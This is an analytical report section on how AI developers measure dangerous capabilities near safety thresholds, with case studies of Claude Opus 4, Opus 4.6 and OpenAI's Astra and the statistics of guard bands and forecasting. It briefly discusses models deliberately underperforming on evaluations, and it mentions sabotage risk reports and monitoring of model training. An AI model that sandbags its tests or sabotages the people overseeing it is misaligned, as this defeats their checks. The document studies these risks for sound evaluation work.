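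Before deploying any covered model, OpenAI runs the automated tests with indicative thresholds described earlier, which it calls scalable evaluations. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the post announcing the framework, advances in reasoning let OpenAI improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so it needs tests that can keep pace.

OpenAI calls its slower tests "deep dives". They include attempts by human experts to misuse the model, assessments by outside organizations, and physical laboratory ("wet-lab") studies. OpenAI uses them to check whether its scalable evaluations measure the right things, so they address systematic error.

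The Safety Advisory Group, the leaders who weigh these results, can find that the model has crossed the threshold and recommend safeguards. If the scores stayed below their indicative thresholds, the group can find that the model has not crossed it and recommend no further action. If the group needs more evidence, it can request a deep dive. It may also request deep dives for models whose scores suggest they are nearing a Critical threshold.

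In principle, this is close to the approach the arithmetic supports, with a quick test for every model and a deeper one for unclear cases. But the framework's rules for measuring capabilities don't define an unclear case. They don't require a standard error beside the score, a minimum number of tasks, or a minimum distance from the indicative threshold. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique posted on an online forum, notes that the framework does not discuss the details of the capability evaluations. The advisory group can consider how reliable the results are, but the rules allow it to reach the same finding whether a score is one point or forty points below the indicative threshold.

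OpenAI could compensate by adding a guard band, setting each indicative threshold well below the point where the danger begins, but the framework doesn't require this either. Using several tests gives some protection. If a model at the capability threshold has an even chance of scoring below each of four indicative thresholds, and the four results are independent, it will score below all of them only about 6% of the time. The results won't be fully independent, though, because a poor scaffold or frequent refusals would lower all four scores.

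If the automated tests miss an ability, the model scores low, and the advisory group has little reason to request a deep dive. OpenAI reduces this risk by also planning periodic deep dives, but it doesn't specify how often they happen.

The framework is more specific about deliberate underperformance than about ordinary weak elicitation, for which OpenAI promises only to take the uncertainty into account. When a model underperforms deliberately, OpenAI suggests either finding an elicitation method that overcomes this or relying on a conservative upper bound for what the model would have scored if it had tried. Such a bound allows for systematic error, as recommended in the previous sections.

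In cybersecurity, OpenAI later began planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach High, instead of waiting for a score to come near the threshold, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). On one set of hacking challenges, GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. When scores can rise 49 points in three months, the last model's distance from a threshold is a poor guide to where the next one will be.

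### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind sets the score that triggers a response low enough to allow for this kind of progress. Its 2025 framework describes "early warning evaluations", each with an alert threshold that flags when a model may reach a critical capability level before the company next runs the tests. The alert threshold must therefore be below the critical level by at least the amount of progress the company expects between tests. If progress speeds up, the company can test more often or lower the alert threshold.

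An alert threshold is meant to be reached while there is still time to prepare, but a model that reaches one of OpenAI's indicative thresholds may already have the dangerous ability.

### What makes a result count as far

Suppose that a new model scores 40% on the invented test, and that progress before the next round of testing could raise a model's score from 35% to 50%. Google DeepMind's approach would set the alert threshold at 35% or lower, so the new model would trigger an alert. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, staff would have to argue that 10 points below 50% is far enough. Their own forecast of progress would weaken that argument, so Anthropic would probably treat the model as over the threshold. Under OpenAI's framework, with an indicative threshold of 50%, the advisory group could clear the model without a deep dive.

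Anthropic and Google DeepMind count a result as far from a threshold if the model is expected to stay below it until the next test. For OpenAI, a result can count as far if it is below the indicative threshold now. OpenAI can reasonably defend this because it tests each covered model before deployment, so it has less need to leave room for the progress of future models. It still needs some room for better elicitation after release.

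Neither Anthropic's policy nor OpenAI's sets aside a specific amount for random error. A developer could allow for progress, weak elicitation and random error together in three steps. First, it would lower the highest acceptable true rate from 50% to 35% to allow for progress. Second, it would apply the earlier elicitation allowance, which lowered a 50% model's score to 35%. The same shift on the logistic curve lowers a 35% model's score to about 22%. Third, it would clear only models that solve 15 or fewer of 100 tasks, which limits the chance of clearing such a model to 5%.

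The 10% model would pass this test about 96% of the time. The 31-task test was long enough before the developer allowed for progress, but the model would now pass it less than 40% of the time. A model this far below the threshold still needs only a fairly rough test, but the test has to be about three times as long for the result to remain valid until the next round.

Testing more often would reduce the margin needed to allow for progress between tests, but the tests might get worse. When Anthropic moved from a three-month to a six-month interval, it explained that the shorter one had forced its teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more comprehensive ones and over improving their methods. A shorter interval makes most sense when the tests are cheap to run and automated, as OpenAI's are, and when someone regularly checks that they still measure the right thing.

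### What later versions changed

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August as the company began its rewrite, calls for a broader approach than the current framework. It also introduces a rule that uses an earlier model as a reference point. OpenAI now requires continuous monitoring of all reinforcement learning and all evaluations that involve tools for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It estimates that this adds about 20% to the inference computation being monitored. For Astra, the requirement covers every use of the model with tools.

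Like Anthropic's fourfold trigger, this rule is based on comparing a model with another model instead of a threshold. It is easy to apply when a model is clearly stronger or weaker than Sol, but it doesn't specify how precisely OpenAI must compare two models of similar ability.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, organizes protections by stage. Models stay in sandboxed environments during research, undergo alignment tests and close monitoring when staff use them, and get protections against misuse and misalignment when the public uses them. OpenAI was still using capability levels that month. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI rated that model Critical under its framework and released it only to a small group of vetted customers.

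Anthropic changed its testing rules more thoroughly. It rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026, mainly because it no longer wanted to bind itself to limits that competitors might ignore. The version that took effect in July (Anthropic, 2026) contains neither the fourfold trigger nor the six-month one. Anthropic also dropped its rule of treating a model as over a threshold unless it could show otherwise.

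Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and some internal ones. Between reports, it must publish a separate analysis if it releases a model "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already publicly analyzed. If an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, Anthropic has 30 days to publish an analysis. It still compares new models with earlier ones, but with no numerical threshold, so an outsider would find it hard to show that Anthropic had failed to publish a required analysis.

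The new policy links rigor to distance from a threshold in one place, and more plainly than version 2.2 did. It recommends that developers argue their AI systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. While the risk is merely plausible, the argument can be fairly simple and rest mostly on what the systems cannot do. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, developers will probably need to add monitoring, internal restrictions and evidence about how the systems tend to behave. However, this is one of the policy's recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic doesn't promise to follow on its own.

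Developers also revise their thresholds, which can move a model closer to one or further from it even if the model stays the same. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated AI research in April 2026 and again in July, and admits that the threshold has been difficult to put into practice. In the July version, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic also considers the threshold met if it observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate, plausibly in large part because of automation. The July revision clarified that steady or slowing progress would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI.

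Anthropic can cross this threshold while every model it has tested is still below it, because an expected doubling is enough. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing of 10 November 2026 in which the company determined that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, Anthropic had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. A more precise test could have reduced that uncertainty, but it would not have settled whether the company had crossed the threshold.

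## What happened when models came close to their thresholds

Between May 2025 and September 2026, several models came so close to a threshold that their developers could no longer easily tell which side the models were on. These models needed precise tests the most. Some went through long, expensive trials, but the developers usually had to decide before anyone had a precise answer.

### Claude Opus 4 and the lower weapons threshold

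Before releasing Claude Opus 4 and a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4, in May 2025, Anthropic had to decide whether either could significantly help people with basic technical training to make a biological or similar weapon. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the safety report on the two models, describes a trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and the others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

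Anthropic measured uplift, the average score with the model divided by the average score without it. Its threat analysis suggested that an uplift of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant risk. The group with only internet access averaged 25%, the Sonnet 4 group 42% (an uplift of 1.70) and the Opus 4 group 63% (an uplift of 2.53).

Both results were in the acceptable range, but Anthropic judged that Opus 4 was too close to 2.8 to be cleared. The error in the trial supports that judgement. If $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average scores with and without the model, and $s_1$ and $s_0$ are their standard errors, the standard error of the logarithm of the uplift is roughly

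$$SE(\ln U) \approx \sqrt{\left(\frac{s_1}{m_1}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{s_0}{m_0}\right)^2}$$

Anthropic reported the averages as 25% ± 13%, 42% ± 11% and 63% ± 13%, without defining the ±. The table gives the conformance probability, here the chance that the true uplift is below 2.8, for three possible meanings of the ±. The figures assume nine people in each group and are approximate because the groups are so small.

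| Meaning of the ± | 95% interval for Opus 4's uplift | Chance that Opus 4 is below 2.8 | Chance that Sonnet 4 is below 2.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of individual scores (standard deviation) | 1.8 to 3.6 | 71% | over 99% |
| Half the width of a 95% confidence interval | 1.4 to 4.4 | 64% | 95% |
| Standard error | 0.8 to 7.6 | 57% | 80% |

Opus 4 is borderline under every interpretation. Sonnet 4 would pass a 95% guard band under the first two but not the third, so even the easier decision, the one about Sonnet 4, depends on a definition that Anthropic left out.

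A larger trial could have settled the question for Opus 4, as far as random error is concerned. On the most favorable reading, a measured uplift of 2.53 would pass a 95% guard band with about 83 people in each group. Anthropic would have needed about 330 people in each group for a 95% chance of a passing result from a model whose true uplift was 2.53. Each person would have worked for two days and had their work graded by experts.

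The other tests gave conflicting results. Opus 4 scored 0.83 on one long virology task, above the 0.8 that Anthropic treated as a sign that a model had crossed the threshold. On a second task it scored 0.72, in the middle zone that called for more evidence. But it beat experts on only 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, and the threshold was 27. A gap of more than three standard errors would normally be enough to show that a model was below the threshold, but Anthropic considered the human grading unreliable. The questions also tested knowledge, which is only part of what a novice needs.

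Anthropic released Opus 4 under the stricter ASL-3 safeguards as a "precautionary, provisional action", without concluding that the model had crossed the threshold. It kept Sonnet 4 under the ASL-2 safeguards. It also judged both models to be well below the higher weapons threshold, which concerns help for state programs. It based that judgment on automated tests and expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help from a model. In this assessment, Anthropic wanted more evidence when a model was closer to a threshold. It accepted fairly rough evidence for the distant threshold and for the weaker model, but refused to clear Opus 4 on the basis of a trial that was too small.

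### A trial in a real laboratory

Writing a good plan is much easier than carrying it out. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how well novices could carry out laboratory work by having 153 of them work in a laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The participants had to work out for themselves how to do a series of tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. They got safety training and four hours of practice with language models, but no instruction in laboratory methods.

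The main outcome was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus commonly used in laboratories. Four people with access to the models did so (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so access to the models might have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it.

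The trial was imprecise because the tasks were much harder than expected. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without the models and 40.4% with them, and about 75 people in each group would have been enough to detect that difference 90% of the time. At the actual success rates, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By the standard formula, they would have needed about 350 people in each group to detect a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% 90% of the time.

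After the trial, the researchers combined all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to a language model multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) from 0.74 to 2.62. For the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.32. People with language models were also further along at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. This suggests that the models helped somewhat, even though they did not raise the number of people who finished.

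The researchers call their trial underpowered, which is true if its purpose was to show that the models help. It may still have been precise enough to rule out a dangerous amount of help, depending on the threshold. The pooled result is roughly normal on a log scale, so it is easy to approximate the chance that the true uplift is below a given level.

| Hypothetical threshold for uplift on a typical task | Chance that the true uplift is below it |
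|---|---|
| 1.5 times | about 59% |
| 2 times | about 87% |
| 2.8 times | about 98% |

A developer that used Anthropic's figure of 2.8 could take the trial as ruling out uplift of that size, while one that set its threshold at 1.5 would learn almost nothing from it. The trial had no such threshold, and the researchers note that there is no consensus on how much uplift counts as meaningful. A better answer first requires an agreed threshold, because without one nobody can tell whether 153 people were enough.

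These probabilities leave out systematic error. Forty percent of the people with access to the models never uploaded an image, although much laboratory work depends on judging what cells look like. More practiced users might have got more help. If better use of the models, or better models, made the uplift 50% larger, the chance that it is below 2.8 would fall from about 98% to about 82%. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. They also supplied the laboratory and materials, so the trial does not show whether a model would help someone obtain them.

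The trial's last session was in August 2025. For most of the trial, the strongest Anthropic model available to participants was Claude Opus 4. By the time the paper appeared in February 2026, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and the work of a junior researcher

For Opus 4.6, the hardest decision concerned the lower of Anthropic's two AI research thresholds, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives the results of automated tests meant to rule out that ability. Failing them would show that a model was below the threshold, but a model below it could also pass. The table shows most of the results.

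| Test | Anthropic's threshold | Opus 4.6's result |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing hard software bugs | more than 22.5 of 45 | 21.24 |
| Small research projects, weighted score | 0.6 | 0.6124 |
| Speeding up low-level code | 100 times faster | 190 times; 427 times with an experimental scaffold |
| Speeding up the training of a small language model | 4 times faster | 34 times |
| Getting a weaker model to play a text-based game | 0.9 | 0.975 |
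| Training a simulated four-legged robot | 12 | 20.96 and 21.99 on two versions |
| Forecasting, hard version (lower is better) | 5.3 | 5.86 |
| Writing a compiler, complex cases | 90% | 65.83% |

The first two results are as close to their thresholds as any in this report. Over 10 runs of the bug-fixing test, Opus 4.6 solved an average of 1.26 fewer problems than the threshold of half. If the problems range evenly from very easy to very hard for the model, as in Miller's calculation, the standard error is about 2 problems. The result is therefore borderline, and a much longer test might have put the model above the threshold.

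However, a borderline result needs precise measurement only if a decision still depends on it, and no decision depended on these two. The bug-fixing test belonged to the checkpoint for two-to-eight-hour software tasks, and Anthropic had already met the requirements that checkpoint triggers. A score above 0.6 on the research-project test meant only that the model needed closer scrutiny, which it was already getting.

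The code speed-up result shows how much elicitation can matter. Anthropic estimates that a 200-fold speed-up would take a human expert about 8 hours and a 300-fold speed-up about 40 hours. Opus 4.6 fell just short of the 8-hour level with the standard scaffold but went well past the 40-hour level with the experimental one. Anthropic took this as a sign that current tools, rather than the model itself, might limit performance.

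Opus 4.6 had passed most of the tests, so Anthropic decided it could no longer use them to rule out that the model had reached the threshold. Instead, it relied mainly on a survey that asked 16 technical staff whether three months of improvements to scaffolding and tools would make it more likely than not that Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely and two thought the model could already replace one.

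Anthropic then contacted the five who had not answered "unlikely". It reports that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or became more pessimistic when they reconsidered, and it gives the final result as 0 of 16. Some other evidence supported this result. Opus 4.6 had failed at a significant number of real tasks at the company that would have been straightforward for a junior researcher, and staff reported that it struggled to manage a week's work without help.

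### What critics made of the survey

Sixteen answers are a small sample. Even if the final result is accurate, 0 out of 16 is compatible with up to 19% of similar staff believing that the model could do the job. The original count of 5 out of 16 is compatible with 14% to 56% believing it.

A larger survey would have reduced this error, but the wording of the question was a more serious problem. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined the same survey, which Anthropic also used in a later risk report. The lowest answer people could choose was a chance of less than 50%. If all 16 people had thought there was a 40% chance that the model could replace a junior researcher, the result would still have been 0 of 16.

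Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who covers AI, made the same objection in *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026). He argues that a threshold isn't ruled out just because the model probably hasn't crossed it, and that even a 10% chance that it has should trigger the stricter rules. The earlier calculation supports the 10% figure if a missed crossing is at least nine times as bad as a false alarm. Mowshowitz also wonders whether the follow-up conversations simply reminded people how important it was not to answer yes.

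METR shared that concern but rated it as minor. It saw only summaries of the conversations, and they gave it no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone. METR also thought it a minor concern that the survey's title and wording may have nudged people toward a low estimate. It worried more that people may misjudge how much AI affects their own work, because programmers' judgements of this had been unreliable in its earlier experiments.

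METR also objected that an AI could speed up AI development dramatically without fully automating research, for example by running all the experiments while humans chose the research direction. A model might therefore be below Anthropic's threshold and already pose the danger that the threshold is supposed to signal, and better measurement of full automation would not solve this.

Anthropic accepted part of the criticism. It told METR that one of the five people had never directly answered the question, so the accurate result was 15 people below 50% and one without a clear answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct this in its report and to make clear that the survey had asked about only "modest" improvements in scaffolding. Anthropic had the right to veto the review's publication, but METR says Anthropic removed nothing.

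METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. It based this largely on its own evaluations of Opus 4.6 and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's original evidence. Anthropic could not have used the lack of reports to decide whether to release the model, because that evidence only became available after the release.

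Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6 was in a "gray zone" where its distance from the threshold was uncertain, and that models in the near future would probably cross the threshold. It concluded that Opus 4.6 was still below the threshold, but also wrote the sabotage risk report that its policy would have required for a model above it.

### The higher weapons threshold moves

Opus 4.6 had also come closer to Anthropic's higher weapons threshold, which applies to a model that could substantially help a state program with moderate resources. The automated tests no longer helped much. For example, Opus 4.6 was the first Anthropic model to pass the rule-out level on all six computational biology tasks. Anthropic therefore relied on trials with experts.

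In the more specific of these trials, experts with doctorates wrote a laboratory protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. Graders looked for 18 possible critical failures, and fewer failures indicated a more capable group. Anthropic originally said that an average below 4.5 failures would be an important warning sign. After further analysis and advice from experts, it lowered that level to 1.8 because it thought this better reflected the difficulty of physically carrying out a complex protocol.

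| Model | Days allowed | Average critical failures | Distance from the old level (4.5) | Distance from the new level (1.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 8.4 | 3.9 | 6.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 6.6 | 2.1 | 4.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 | 5.6 | 1.1 | 3.8 |

The change more than tripled Opus 4.5's distance from the threshold without any new measurement of the model. The lower level may well be more realistic, since a protocol with four critical failures is unlikely to work as written. But Anthropic revised the threshold after a model had come within about one failure of the old level. To avoid this situation, Gekker and colleagues advised experts to argue about a threshold while designing the evaluation.

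The trial also has a systematic error that is not visible in the averages. Opus 4.6 seems less dangerous than the older Opus 4.5, but its group had one day less to work. Failures fell with each increase in the days allowed, so the trial cannot separate the effect of the model from the effect of time. Anthropic acknowledges that the different conditions may explain some of the differences in results. A state program would have far more than four days, and the trial gives little indication of how many failures would remain after a few months.

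A second trial asked 20 molecular biologists to design novel biological workflows over three days. Those with a model scored about twice as high as those without one, but the graders did not broadly consider any plan highly creative or likely to succeed. Anthropic had said in advance that it would want both a significant difference and at least some complete successes before treating the result as a warning. Requiring complete successes makes sense for a threshold about real weapons, but a trial with so few participants could easily miss an occasional success.

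Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 was below the higher threshold and did not add the next level of safeguards. It described this conclusion as less clear than it would have liked. Larger trials would not have removed all of its uncertainty, because secrecy also limited what it could learn about the likely attackers and the abilities they lack.

### The zone of ambiguity

Later in February 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a general account of the problem along with its rewritten policy. It had found its thresholds far more ambiguous than it expected, because models had clearly approached some of them without clearly passing them. Anthropic called this the "zone of ambiguity" and gave biology as the example. Its models now passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing did not show that the risk was high, because the tests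 covered only part of what an attacker needs.

Anthropic supported a large wet-lab trial, probably the one with 153 novices, to help settle the matter, but found the results ambiguous. It added that more powerful models are already available by the time such studies finish.

This delay limits how useful precision can be. A larger study has less random error, but it usually takes longer to recruit for, run and analyze, and models improve in the meantime. In the invented test, suppose that models gain 15 points during a study. A very precise study finds that the tested model's true rate is 40%, which is 10 points below the threshold, but by then the developer has replaced it with a model that is probably at about 55%, above the threshold. Tripling the number of participants would widen this gap if it delayed the result further.

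Delay does less harm when the model is far from the threshold. If the study had put the old model at 10%, the same rate of progress would leave the new one at about 25%, still well below the threshold. Slow, careful studies are therefore easiest to use far from the threshold, where precision is least needed. A developer can partly avoid the delay by recruiting more people at once rather than running the study for longer, or by testing an early version of the next model. Both cost more, and the early version may be less capable than the released one.

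Chris Painter of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, describes a similar problem across the field. Models now do so well on question-and-answer tests that it is becoming hard to rule out any threat with those tests. Developers have to choose between quick but imprecise surveys of researchers and randomized trials that take a great deal of time and money. Painter also asks what society should do about a danger that nobody can rule out but nobody has yet demonstrated.

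Anthropic gave three reasons for changing its policy: the zone of ambiguity, a political climate that had turned against regulation, and the fact that the safeguards it had imagined for its higher levels would be very hard for one company to build. As an example of the last, it cited a RAND report that calls security against the most capable governments "currently not possible". Under the original policy, Anthropic had hoped that evidence of a crossed threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act too. But a company that is unsure whether its own model has crossed a threshold has little evidence to show them.

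The rewritten policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also adds public safety goals, which Anthropic will grade itself on but does not treat as firm commitments, and requires outside experts to review some of its Risk Reports. These changes make the company's reasoning easier to check but do not make a borderline result clearer. A borderline result also has less automatic effect now, because Anthropic dropped the rule of treating a model as over the threshold unless it could show otherwise.

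### OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold

OpenAI had ruled out the Critical cyber threshold for Sol partly because the model failed to complete a working attack. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the threshold for its newer model, Astra, and it restricted internal work on that model. By 1 September, it had concluded that Astra met the threshold.

OpenAI's August announcement that it could not rule out the threshold required only a finding that its argument for Sol no longer held, but its September announcement that Astra had reached the threshold required positive evidence of the ability. As explained earlier, such evidence needs no allowance for weak elicitation. A developer would learn more from one verified attack of the kind that Sol failed to complete than from thousands of additional short hacking challenges, and demonstrating one could take much less time than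 proving that no tester could ever get the model to complete such an attack.

OpenAI restricted Astra before it had the second answer. If the model had turned out to be below the threshold, the company would have lost a few weeks of some internal work. Waiting until September to act would have meant using a Critical model under weaker controls during those weeks.

### Precaution in place of precision

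In three of these cases, the developer took precautions without first establishing which side of the threshold the model was on. Anthropic added safeguards to Opus 4 and wrote the sabotage report for Opus 4.6, and OpenAI restricted Astra. This seems to count against the claim that borderline results need rigorous tests, since the developers made defensible decisions without them.

Anthropic could decide whether Opus 4 needed stricter safeguards using rough estimates of the model's uplift and of the harm a wrong decision would do. On the most favorable reading of the Opus 4 trial, there was a 71% chance that the uplift was in the acceptable range. If each kind of error does a fixed amount of harm, releasing the model without stricter safeguards would have been the better choice only if missing a threshold crossing was less than about 2.4 times as bad as a false alarm. Few people would put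 the ratio for biological weapons that low, so Anthropic had no need to recruit hundreds of people for a better trial. It later reported that it had been able to add the safeguards at a reasonable cost.

Near a threshold, a developer needs a precise evaluation to clear a model, but it needs much less precision if it is willing to treat the model as dangerous. This fits the arithmetic of guard bands, in which a less precise test causes more false alarms but does not make a dangerous release more likely. The original claim was therefore too broad, because it rested on the assumption that the developer had to find out whether the model had crossed the threshold.

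Precaution also took little extra work for Opus 4.6's research abilities. Crossing the lower AI research threshold would have required ASL-3 security, which was already in place, and a written case that the risks from misaligned goals were acceptable, which Anthropic prepared anyway. The flaws in the survey are therefore less serious than they would have been if the model's release had depended on it. Peter Barnett, who co-wrote the earlier paper on the limits of evaluations, was more critical. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, he thought Anthropic's original commitments would probably have required it to pause development. He may be right about the 2023 policy, but the policy in force in early 2026 did not require a pause at this threshold.

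The decision on the higher weapons threshold is harder to defend in this way. Anthropic had doubts about the rule-out and still did not take the precaution. The next level of safeguards was largely undefined, and the company thought it might be unable to build parts of it alone. Applying it to Opus 4.6 could have meant holding the model back indefinitely. Anthropic may have been right that the model was below the threshold, and the expert trials gave it reasons to think so. But it accepted more doubt where the possible harm was greater, apparently because the precaution would have been so much more burdensome.

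The rule for unequal losses allows for this in principle, because if the losses from a false alarm and a missed crossing both grow tenfold, the required conformance probability stays the same. But a company that counts mainly its own losses is likely to underweight the missed crossing.

Anthropic could protect its own models while still unsure how capable they were, but it could not use that uncertainty to convince competitors or governments to do the same. A precise result would have been valuable for persuading them, even though it would not have changed how Anthropic released Opus 4.

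A developer that expects inconclusive evaluations near a threshold has to prepare safeguards before the model is ready. Anthropic had its ASL-3 safeguards ready in May 2025, so it could activate them while the evidence was still unclear. It had no equivalent ready for the higher weapons threshold in February 2026. When a test was inconclusive, it had to choose between holding the model back and releasing it without full confidence that the model was below the threshold.

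## Reasons to measure carefully even when a model is far below

A developer has to know roughly when its models will reach the threshold to have safeguards ready in time. Test results can help forecast that date, but premise 1 assumed they had only one use, choosing between two actions. Developers also use scores to plan new tests, compare models and check safeguards. Some of these uses need more precision than the release decision does, even when a model is far below the threshold.

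### Forecasting the crossing date

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes present practice as setting a safety buffer in effective compute or in months, then finding a test result that indicates a model is that far from the threshold. A buffer in months depends on a forecast. If capability doubles every $D$ months and the threshold is $G$ times the model's current level, the time left is

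$$t = D \times \log_2 G$$

METR's time horizon has grown in roughly this way. In January 2026, before the March correction, METR estimated that it had doubled every 89 days since 2024. In May, the UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* put the doubling time at 4.2 months, based on the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, gives roughly four months. These estimates come from software and cyber tasks, and other abilities may grow at different rates.

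If a capability doubles every four months and the current model is a factor of four below the threshold, the threshold is two doublings, or eight months, away. If the estimate of the model's level is off by a factor of two in either direction, the real gap is twofold or eightfold, and the threshold is four or twelve months away.

| Gap to the threshold | Time left, doubling every 4 months | Range if the level is off by a factor of 2 | Time left, doubling every 89 days | Time left, doubling every 4.2 months |
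|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 8 months | 4 to 12 months | 5.8 months | 8.4 months |
| 64-fold | 24 months | 20 to 28 months | 17.5 months | 25.2 months |

An error in the model's level moves the forecast date by four months at any distance. If safeguards take six months to build, those four months could make the developer late at a fourfold gap but not at a 64-fold gap. The effect of an error in the doubling time grows with distance. The difference between METR's estimate and the Institute's moves the date by less than three months at a fourfold gap and by almost eight at a 64-fold gap. A long-range forecast therefore depends heavily on the trend, which comes partly from the scores of older and weaker models.

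Suppose a developer tests five models, released three months apart, and their true capability doubles every four months. If weak elicitation halves the first model's measured level, a straight line fitted to the logarithms of the five results gives a doubling time of about 3.2 months. The forecast time to close a 64-fold gap then falls from 24 months to 19. The same error on the third model would leave the slope unchanged, because that model is in the middle of the period.

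In 2024, Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. It thought the evaluations were unlikely to have underestimated the models' capabilities by much, which may have been a good enough reason to release those models. But if a developer tests its next model with better techniques, part of the apparent progress between models comes from the better testing.

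The best argument against measuring carefully this early is that a developer that keeps its old models can usually retest them when it needs a trend, using the same methods for all of them. This works well for automated tests but poorly for trials with people, which would cost as much the second time. A developer also can't predict a sudden jump from careful early scores. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the example of FrontierMath, on which the best score rose from 2% to 25% within months of the benchmark's release. A developer would have to leave a buffer for such jumps however well it had measured the earlier models.

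Retesting also matters when the test changes. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compares the results of seven models on the old and new versions of METR's time-horizon test. Each doubling on the old version corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.39). A doubling time of 4 months on the old test would become about 3.3 months on the new one, without any change in the models. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% difference in slope between the versions would take about 31 models tested on both, if they were spread out like the original seven. Some of those would have to be old models that nobody needs to test for a release decision.

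*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes using forecasts to avoid running a human trial for every new model. Researchers would use trials on older models to learn how benchmark scores relate to how much models help people. They could then use a new model's benchmark scores to predict how much it would help, and run new trials only as spot checks or when the predicted help passes a set level. The forecasts' accuracy would depend on the earlier trials, so a careful trial on a weak model could be useful long after that model's release.

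### When old scores decide whether a threshold is crossed

When a threshold depends on the rate of progress, earlier models' scores affect the decision. For example, a doubling in the rate of AI progress can meet Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. Under the July 2026 version, Anthropic compares the current rate with the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions, and with the fastest rate it has seen without such contributions over at least three model generations. An error in an old score changes that comparison, even if the old model was far below every threshold when Anthropic tested it.

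*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released in April 2026. It uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Mythos scored 161 and Claude Opus 4.5, released 134 days earlier, scored 145, so scores rose by about 43.6 points a year. The baseline is the 16-point gap between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which were released 357 days apart, or about 16.4 points a year. Progress was therefore about 2.7 times as fast as in the baseline period.

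Anterola and colleagues propose a threshold of five times the baseline rate, sustained for at least three months, so by their measure Mythos had not crossed it. The estimated speed-up is closer to Anthropic's threshold of a doubling. The scores behind the estimate are slightly imprecise because Anterola and colleagues read them off a graph. If the true score of Claude 3 Opus was 118 instead of 122, the speed-up falls to about 2.1, and if it was 126, the speed-up rises to about 3.6. If the true score of Opus 4.5 was 149, the speed-up is 2.0. Benchmark scores alone also can't show how much of the speed-up came from automation.

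Premise 2, that an error changes nothing if it leaves the estimate on the same side of the threshold, therefore fails for thresholds defined by a rate. Retesting can correct some of these errors, but only if the old models are still available and one test can measure both old and new models well.

### Building the tests in time

A developer can run a precise test only if someone has already built it. That means writing the tasks, finding experts to solve them, and checking the scoring. A wet-lab trial can take so long that stronger models are available before the results. Even with a finished set of tasks, a time-horizon evaluation typically takes METR at least one to two weeks.

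Some developers have planned to delay full dangerous-capability evaluations until their models are stronger. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes an "AGI Readiness Policy" in which a developer promises that once its models exceed 50% on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, it will put a full system of these evaluations in place before substantial further development or public release. This saves work while models are weak, but the developer must later either build the tests quickly or stop and wait for them. This approach also relies on a coding score to give enough warning of other dangerous abilities.

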